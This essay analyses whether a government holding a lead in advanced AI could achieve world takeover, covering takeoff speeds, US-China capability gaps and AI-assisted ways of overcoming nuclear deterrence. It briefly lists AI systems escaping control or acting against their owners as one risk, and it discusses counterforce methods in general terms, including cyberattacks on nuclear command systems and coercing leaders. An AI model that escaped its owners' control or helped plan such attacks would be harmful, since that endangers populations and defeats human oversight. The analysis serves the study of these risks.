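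In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a valuable machine usually comes first. Many companies are trying to build useful AI, so someone should build and sell a system that does most of the work before anyone builds one that does all of it. The economy would then have changed, and other countries would have had warning, by the time the most powerful system arrived.

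The usual reply compares people with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, yet people can build cities and spacecraft and chimpanzees cannot, so a modest change may sometimes make an enormous difference. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies work on useful abilities directly and would exploit smaller gains along the way. This seems right for abilities that people can sell, but it is less reassuring about a secret government project or a company that keeps its best models for its own research.

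Gradual improvement can still be very fast by the standards of governments. If world output doubled in four years and then doubled again in one, most arms programmes and treaty negotiations would be too slow to keep up. Christiano's argument is good evidence against a takeover that nobody sees coming, but it does not rule out one that rivals watch for two years without finding a way to stop it.

### The evidence from 2026

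METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people, mostly in software work. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports a limit of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later. The limit had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later found an error that had raised the recent figures by up to a quarter. It put the limit for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above that level unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

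Ord considers these time horizons a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. A model that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have original ideas. The trend also does not show what is causing the progress. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

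Companies' internal figures are more direct evidence of how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if they are accurate, research did not necessarily become much faster. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

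Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust the fourfold figure.

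Cunningham and colleagues used that figure to test whether the loop was already strong enough to accelerate progress without more staff or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. An improvement in algorithms that makes computing power 2.7 times as effective raises the score by about 6.5 points. With an r of 1, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

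Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining progress would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has probably not reached that threshold yet, though the gain from each point seems to be increasing.

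The result is sensitive to its assumptions. With algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, below either threshold. The inputs to research may also have begun to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean a lower r and a higher threshold.

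A takeover would also require abilities beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an intelligence explosion limited to easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one that covers all kinds of work. A government might then have an AI that was superhuman at breaking into computers and improving algorithms but only moderately good at running a factory or predicting what an enemy would do. That government could have an overwhelming advantage in cyberattacks and still be unable to occupy a country.

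### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends. They reported in 2020 that ten events had each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of messages
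- the Paris Gun of 1918, in the altitude that a man-made object reached
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a span
- the first nuclear weapons, in the energy of explosives for their weight
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- a ceramic superconductor in 1987, in the temperature at which superconductors work

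Large jumps happen, but they are uncommon, and probably less common than ten events in forty trends suggests. The researchers looked for technologies in which a jump seemed likely, and each trend covered decades or centuries.

A jump on one measure can also make less difference than its size suggests. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy for their weight as ordinary explosives. But American bombers using ordinary incendiaries killed about as many people in one night over Tokyo in March 1945 as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima that August. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship but lost money carrying passengers.

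On the other hand, a century of progress may be too strict a test for AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a jump of only two years makes them nine times as efficient. AI Impacts might not count this as a large jump, but it could matter a great deal to two countries that had been nearly level.

### What experts expect

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this result and adds that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers therefore take such an acceleration seriously, but expertise in building AI does not make them good at forecasting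 its effects on every other technology.

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave it 8%.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. His estimate is compatible with METR's lower figures, because an AI could do all the work of building its successor and still take as long as people do now.

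## How large a lead one government could hold

The doubling formula for self-copying factories also applies to AI. If capability doubles every D months and the rival is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Lead (L) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 | about 17 million |

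A six-month lead gives a government little advantage if capability doubles once a year, but it might be enough to overwhelm a rival if capability doubles every month. This assumes that the rival follows the same path at the same speed, only later.

A ratio of this kind does not measure relative military power. At the two growth rates METR found for its time horizons, a country seven months ahead would have AI that could handle tasks between two and five times as long as its rival's AI could, but it would not have five times as many ships, missiles, trained crews or allies. A small advantage could also matter more than the ratio suggests. A country that finds a flaw in a rival's air-defence software a week before the rival repairs it can switch off the radars, but finding it a week later would be useless. Many AI tests also report percentages, which do not form meaningful ratios, so a model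 that scores 90% does not have twice the ability of one that scores 45%.

### How quickly rivals matched earlier technologies

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a lead of months could be enough for the first superintelligence to stop its competitors. To judge how likely such a lead is, he looks at when various countries acquired six strategic technologies. These are the dates for the first two countries in each case:

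| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
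| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on definitions. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one until November 1955, so the gap would be three years if only two-stage bombs count.

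Bostrom infers that the result depends on how long machine intelligence takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started. If it takes decades, several projects will be under way at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen, because the gaps between rivals have usually been about that long.

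The history is a reasonable guide to how far apart two determined superpowers tend to be, but it covers few cases, and in all of them the second country was spending heavily to catch up. Other countries took much longer. Shulman and Armstrong, in an outline for the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, note that the next three nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1952, 1960 and 1964, and that Britain, the first of the three, needed seven years despite the inside help it got from taking part in the Manhattan Project.

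### Whether the race would be winner-take-all

Shulman and Armstrong do not expect the direct use of AI in weapons to upset the balance between leading powers, because a state slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worry instead about how fast new weapons would arrive. A government might run a secret programme to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then use that AI to speed up all its other research. Rivals only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. Shulman and Armstrong think a gap of that size is much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader disarm its nuclear rivals.

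In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner similarly expects superintelligence to compress a century of military advances into less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. A five-year lead rarely decides a war between great powers, so his argument holds only if the lead is longer or the pace is faster.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, tried to estimate how large a lead one project would need to take over the world. He started from Christiano's view that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast, rather than from a sudden intelligence explosion. He argued that several times in the previous 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. One new warship could sink a fleet of old ones. If progress went 10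 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. He thought leads of that length were common in technology, and that spying and leaks would not speed up nearly as much as research did. Even with gradual progress, he put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

Others disputed the thirty-year figure. One commenter argued that if the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, its army would soon have run out of fuel, because the industry and trade it relied on did not yet exist. He also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with far newer weapons than its opponents had and still suffered a political defeat. Another objected that Kokotajlo had taken his figure from the largest countries and applied it to companies, which would start with a tiny share of the world's resources and so need a much longer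 lead.

Christiano objected that companies use one another's private discoveries all the time, by buying products that contain them, and pay for this by selling products of their own. A company that kept its best technology to itself would earn less, buy fewer computers and fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support an unprofitable company for years, and that a government could tax the rest of the economy to pay for a secret project. The point about taxes makes his argument stronger for a government than for a company. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

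Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his own argument, which had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a leader makes 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. When public research speeds up, the rival speeds up too and needs less time to reach the leader's current level. The leader may have more secret ideas than before but be fewer months ahead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

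Faster progress increases the leader's advantage only if its lead in time does not shrink in proportion. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability doubles once a year, which makes it 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If progress then becomes ten times as fast, capability doubles every 1.2 months. A leader still six months ahead would be 32 times as capable as its rival, but if the lead also shrank tenfold, to about 18 days, the leader would still be only 1.4 times as capable. The lead would stay at six months if each country accelerated only through its own secret work, because the rival would have to wait for its own AI to reach the same level. It would shrink if both drew on the same new research, chips and published models.

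In the reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace argued that until an AI project produces most of its own improvements, it gets them mainly from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. To widen its lead, a project would therefore have to be ahead when its AI takes over the research, and then stop sharing the results. This route is narrower than the one Shulman and Armstrong describe, but a government with a secret laboratory could follow it.

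### The gap between the United States and China

The United States and China are the only countries with a realistic claim to the lead. The most useful estimate of the gap between them comes from Epoch AI, which measures how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the index has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

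Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Whenever the best open-weight model is Chinese, China as a whole is no further behind than that model.

Other sources give very different impressions. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Stanford AI Index for 2026 describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed" because they have traded first place on benchmarks several times. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months but doesn't explain how it was measured. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. The US government's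 Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford compares scores and Epoch AI compares dates. If the best American model gets 97% on a test and the best Chinese model gets 94%, the gap looks trivial, but China is nine months behind if an American company first reached 94% nine months ago. Scores also bunch together near the top of any test that has become too easy.

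The size of the measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Any company can choose tests that suit its model, or train the model on similar questions. The American government used some non-public tests, which makes this harder, but it has its own interest in showing that American models are better.

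The comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If an American company uses its best system for its own research for six months before selling it, the public figures understate its lead. A Chinese company could also hold back its best system. Secret systems matter most for a takeover, so seven months is only a rough estimate of the lead a government might hold.

The American advantage is larger in computing power. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's AI cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. If computing power for AI doubles every seven months, as it has recently, a fivefold advantage equals about 16 months of growth. However, the figures are more than a year old, and they count chips by location, so China's share excludes the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

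China leads in much of what a country needs to turn designs into machines. According to The Cipher Brief, it installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries together, and ranks first in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's open models strengthen this industrial base. If American AI designed a better drone, China might still be able to build more of the older kind before the US finished its first new one.

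The United States and China may be pursuing different goals in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. One of these is AI that controls robots, which some researchers think could lead to general intelligence by a different path. If so, the American lead, which is measured mostly on tests of language and programming, could disappear without warning. Otherwise, China may be investing in the less useful technology, and the American lead will grow.

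### What shrinks a lead

A rival can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, so the developer's lead in that model ends that day. Open releases now mostly help countries other than the leader, because the best American companies keep their strongest models closed.

Competitors can still learn from a closed model through distillation. They send it a very large number of questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones, which costs much less than working out how to do so from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling on a large scale, and says that this and evasion of export controls have let them stay close behind. A developer can stop distillation completely only by not selling access to the model, which would mean losing the revenue.

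A rival could catch up faster by stealing the model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored as ordinary computer data. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which at one byte each would fit on a single large storage drive. A spy who stole a secret model's weights would erase its owner's lead in that model, but the thief would still need chips to run it. If two countries had the same model, the one with five times as much computing power could run five times as many copies. The thief would also lack the experience of the people who built the model and might need months to learn how to improve it, a delay that could decide the race if capability doubled every month.

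Methods also spread when researchers move. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal, and the United States attracts many of the best. A researcher who goes home or moves to another company brings knowledge of which expensive experiments failed. A government could forbid researchers on a secret project to leave, but it would then have trouble recruiting the foreigners American laboratories rely on.

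### What widens a lead

The United States tries to maintain its lead mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped distillation and closed loopholes such as smuggling and access to computers outside China, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. At one doubling every four months, extending the lead from seven months to 24 would raise the leader's advantage from about 3.4 times to 64 times.

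Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China since 2017 to argue for military contracts and against regulation. Some of the people involved believe what they say, and Anthropic's interest does not make its forecast wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. The gap has narrowed despite the controls, and the Cipher Brief article concludes, contrary to Anthropic, that they have lost much of their effect. The narrowing does not show this, because the gap might have closed altogether without the controls, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips.

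Secrecy also helps a leader, because rivals have to repeat more of the work themselves, and AI companies are becoming more secretive. Fudan University's analysis of the 2026 AI Index reports that the average score for openness about how companies build their models fell from 58 to 40. But if a company hides its training methods and still sells access to the model, rivals can use the model's outputs to train their own, which is called distillation. If it hides the model entirely, it loses that income and needs other funding. A government could pay to keep both the methods and the model secret.

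AI-run research could widen a lead more than anything else, if the leader's AI improved itself faster than a rival's people and weaker AI could improve theirs. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled two competing economies that differed in technology, use of AI and hardware. In some simulations the follower caught up by copying and investing, but in others a modest early lead grew until the follower could no longer compete. Self-improving AI was one cause, but a leader could also pull that far ahead by learning from wider use of its AI or by spending the profits on more hardware.

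Sytsma found that a follower did much better if it acted while the gap was small. It could often delay or avoid a lasting disadvantage when the leader was growing through use and investment, but had little influence once self-improvement was well under way. The model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and never escapes control. The results show what to watch for, but not which case is more likely.

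### From a lead to national power

A country could lead in AI without becoming much stronger. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is close or already exists and argues that having it would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this might not work.

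Stokes names five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- AI systems that act against their owners' wishes or escape control on a large scale
- political effects of all these changes

The first three would usually help the leader. Loss of control could ruin it, and the political effects could go either way. For example, a government whose citizens had lost their jobs to AI might have to deal with unrest at home instead of threatening its rivals.

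Stokes also divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The third phase lasts as long as the lead, and a government that wanted to use AGI to take over the world would have to finish, or at least make itself unstoppable, before that phase ended. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would shorten the phase, and China could make the same preparations.

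The phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI might arrive gradually or in secret. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian account of the study, explains why AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Chips, data centres, power stations and engineers all have civilian uses, so finding them does not prove that a secret project exists. This would help the leading government hide its work, but that government would also find it harder to judge its own lead. If it wrongly believed it was a year ahead, it could begin an attack that it had no time to complete.

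In Stokes's judgment, Beijing has not so far treated AGI as its main goal, though its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. In January 2025 SCSP, an American think tank, counted at least two Chinese programmes that openly aimed at AGI, while the United States had no declared national AGI programme. American companies led anyway, so having such a programme is a poor guide to who is ahead.

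Many people doubt that AI will become decisive at any particular point. The Cipher Brief article argues that AI improves continuously, with no threshold that gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage, and that the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most. It adds that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a new model. If the United States had a seven-month lead but took a year to certify its models, its soldiers could be using a worse model than the one China had just released. American civilians are not especially quick to adopt AI either. The United States ranks 24th in the world for the use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population, according to The Next Web (2026).

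Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better AI model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. This is a strong objection for today's AI. An intelligence explosion would weaken it, because even continuous improvement can produce an enormous gap if it is fast enough, and very capable AI might also help with manufacturing and logistics. But that help would have to come before rivals caught up.

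Any government would also face the difficulty that companies hold the lead in AI. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year, according to Segal. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), calls it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The companies also have the engineers, the models and the best knowledge of what those models can do.

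To use the lead, a government would first have to take control of at least one of these companies, which might resist, and then adapt the company's AI to military work. Its rival's AI would keep improving in the meantime. If a country is seven months ahead and its government needs six months to take control, only one month of the lead is left. With capability doubling every month, the government would begin its campaign with AI about twice as capable as its rival's. Had it been in control from the start, its AI would have been 128 times as capable.

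## Whether advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so if the United States or China tried to take over the world, eight others could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Until these weapons were invented, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's civilians. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out in 1966 that a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing.

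The political scientist James Fearon builds on this point with the example of North Korea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot invade without risking its own cities and has failed to make the Kim government give up its weapons. Fearon infers that a country with AGI could have by far the strongest economy and army in the world and still be unable to take much territory from a nuclear power.

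Others think AI could remove the threat of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as warning that AI might find and destroy a rival's hidden missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. If this is right, the first country with superintelligence might soon have the only usable nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

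### What second-strike capability consists of

A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The number that would survive matters more than the total, so 50 missiles that an enemy cannot find are a better deterrent than 500 sitting in the open.

Nuclear powers protect their forces in several ways:

- Submarines can stay hidden under the ocean for months. Britain relies on them entirely, and the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does.
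- Mobile launchers are large lorries that carry missiles between hiding places such as tunnels. Russia and China have them, but the American public would probably not accept them on its roads.
- Silos are reinforced underground shafts. Rivals know where they are, so a silo protects its missile only if the attacking warhead lands too far away.
- Bombers can disperse to other airfields or stay in the air.
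- Command systems detect an attack, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. The American one combines more than 150 separate systems.

A country can also save its silo-based missiles by launching them before an attack arrives, which is known as launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 assessment of China's military described Chinese progress towards this capability, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon also disclosed that China had fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in a test a year earlier. Chinese officials say only that they are improving early warning, rapid response and the survivability of their forces. If China succeeds, an attacker will have to blind its warning system as well as hit its silos.

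### Disarming strikes before AI

Strategists were looking for ways to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, which they call counterforce, long before modern AI. Lieber and Press, two American political scientists, agree that neither superpower could have disarmed the other after the mid-1960s, but they think later technology changed this. In 2006 they argued that the United States could destroy every Russian strategic launcher in a first strike, or would soon be able to. *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, a commentary from the same year, found their argument convincing only at first sight.

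*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues more generally that more accurate missiles have made hardened silos less safe and better sensors have made nuclear forces harder to hide. It adds that accurate nuclear attacks could create almost no fallout, so a leader might expect to kill far fewer people. Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In a published letter, the MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald replied that better technology does not by itself show that a new era has begun, and asked for much stronger evidence.

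The Cold War offers some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which suggests that a country's forces can be more vulnerable than it thinks for years. But the United States was never close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear weapons at once.

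### Finding hidden forces

AI could help most by analysing evidence that governments already collect. American satellites, aircraft and listening stations produce more data than analysts can examine. AI could compare all of it and pick out faint patterns, such as a lorry that leaves the same tunnel every few nights. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI could learn to recognise them from the many photographs. To find submarines, AI could combine sonar with satellite images of surface wakes and measurements of the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull.

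In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), first published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that all this would make hidden weapons easier to find, but doubt that it would make a complete first strike possible. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound bends and fades as it passes through layers of different temperature. Missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. A day after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of open sea, roughly the size of Cambodia.

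Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A state can put nets over its roads, build dummy launchers, play recorded submarine sounds underwater or feed false information to the enemy's spies. If its launchers drive twice as fast, an attacker has to search up to four times the area. Russia and China can keep submarines in defended waters near their coasts. Fearon mentions a suggestion that nuclear powers could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not go. Most of these measures don't require a country to match the leader's AI.

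Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that no computer could combine all this sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he might not go that far. A problem that is intractable in general can have easy cases, and an attacker might find a good approximate solution. Geist's argument about missing information is stronger, since even a perfect mind cannot locate a submarine from recordings that contain no trace of it.

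OpenAI's paper on AI and international security gives a reason to worry about the longer term. The United States is building twelve *Columbia*-class missile submarines and expects to use them for decades. If AI produced a century of military science every decade, then before the last submarine went on its first patrol, detection science would already be more advanced than it was expected to be when the submarines retired. This does not show that better detection is physically possible, but it weakens forecasts that assume science will continue at its usual pace. Those may include the researcher Tom Stefanick's forecast that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

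### Missile defence

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch from Russia or China, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit the warheads among them. AI could predict the objects' paths, tell warheads from decoys and perhaps design lighter interceptors. This would improve the defence, especially against a small attack.

Decoys are effective partly because space has no air to slow them down, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path until they re-enter the atmosphere, when there is little time left to shoot. A decoy also usually costs much less than an interceptor, so the attacker can add targets faster than the defender can add shots. An AI would need good data about enemy decoys, and the enemy could hide that data or stage misleading tests. According to Winter-Levy, Americans are discussing spending about $3.5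 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities and hide them there, much as smugglers bring large quantities of drugs across borders every year. The leading state would have to rule out every such method before it could rely on its missile defence.

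Building thousands of interceptors would also take years. Other states would see the factories and launch sites, as they would see millions of sensors going into the sea. Machines that build machines could speed up the construction, but other states would still see it.

### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker may not need to find submarines if it can keep orders to fire from reaching their crews. Press argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that better accuracy and sensors especially threaten command systems. AI could add to this threat by finding software flaws that let an attacker disable warning radars or block orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible route and the hardest to assess, because outsiders know little about these networks. The danger may grow as governments replace old wired equipment with digital systems.

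A government can disconnect its most important equipment from outside networks, send the same order by several methods and keep codes on paper. Some command bunkers in the United States, Russia and China lie at least 700 metres under solid rock, where people could survive even a direct nuclear hit. An attacker who has broken into a network must also stay there unnoticed, perhaps for years. If the defender found the intruder, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

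Cutting a country's communications may not prevent it from retaliating. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the UK. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Perimeter would apparently launch the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with its commanders.

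Fearon adds that a successful cyberattack would probably have only a temporary effect. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. A cyberattack is therefore more useful for delaying retaliation than for disarming a country by itself. A delay of a few hours might still make a large difference to an attacker who already knew where most of the weapons were.

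### Weapons nobody has built

Aschenbrenner's best-known suggestion is that superintelligence would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, are not sure he is right. If each drone weighed 100 grams, a billion of them would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Today's drones of that size fly for well under an hour, so larger vehicles would have to carry them most of the way, and the drones could not reach a submarine at sea. Self-copying factories might be able to build enough drones, but this would not extend their range.

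This criticism assumes that the weapon would resemble a modern drone. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would have powers people traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Any list of today's methods for overcoming nuclear deterrence is incomplete, just as a physicist listing ways to destroy a city in 1900 would have left out nuclear fission. But our ignorance of future methods does not make a weapon that could disarm a nuclear state likely. And if people cannot judge what a superintelligence can do, a president deciding whether to use such a weapon cannot judge whether the superintelligence's plan will work. The analogy to gorillas losing out to humans is also limited, because gorillas had no means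 of destroying human cities.

Fearon thinks that discussing policy is pointless if people can attribute any ability at all to AI. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose between two plans, the AI could not know the result before the order went out. A submarine commander could choose a route in the same way. The AI also could not reliably predict one particular outcome of a process that depends on millions of unseen details, such as a war.

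Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control minds. If an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people responsible for retaliation into not launching their missiles, it would not have to find the missiles. Complete control over a rival's leaders seems far-fetched, but a government would have far fewer people to corrupt than weapons to track. However, it could never be sure that it had reached everyone.

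### The arithmetic of complete success

Suppose that N weapons survive the first blow, and that the attacker has an independent probability p of stopping each of them, by any method. The chance that none arrives is

p^N

| Surviving weapons (N) | Chance that none arrives if p = 0.99 | Chance that none arrives if p = 0.999 | p needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | about 0.995 |
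| 100 | 37% | 90% | about 0.9995 |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | about 0.9998 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | about 0.99995 |

A defence that stops 99 out of 100 weapons on average would probably let at least one through in an attack with 100 weapons, and would have about an 8% chance of letting through three or more.

An attacker can reach a high p by combining several mediocre methods. If cyberattack stops 90% of the weapons, strikes destroy 90% of the rest before they launch, and missile defence stops 90% of what remains, then p is 0.999. This is probably the best arithmetical argument that AI could matter, because AI would not have to perfect any one technology. However, the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. If all three rely on the same AI to tell real weapons from decoys, one mistake could defeat all of them.

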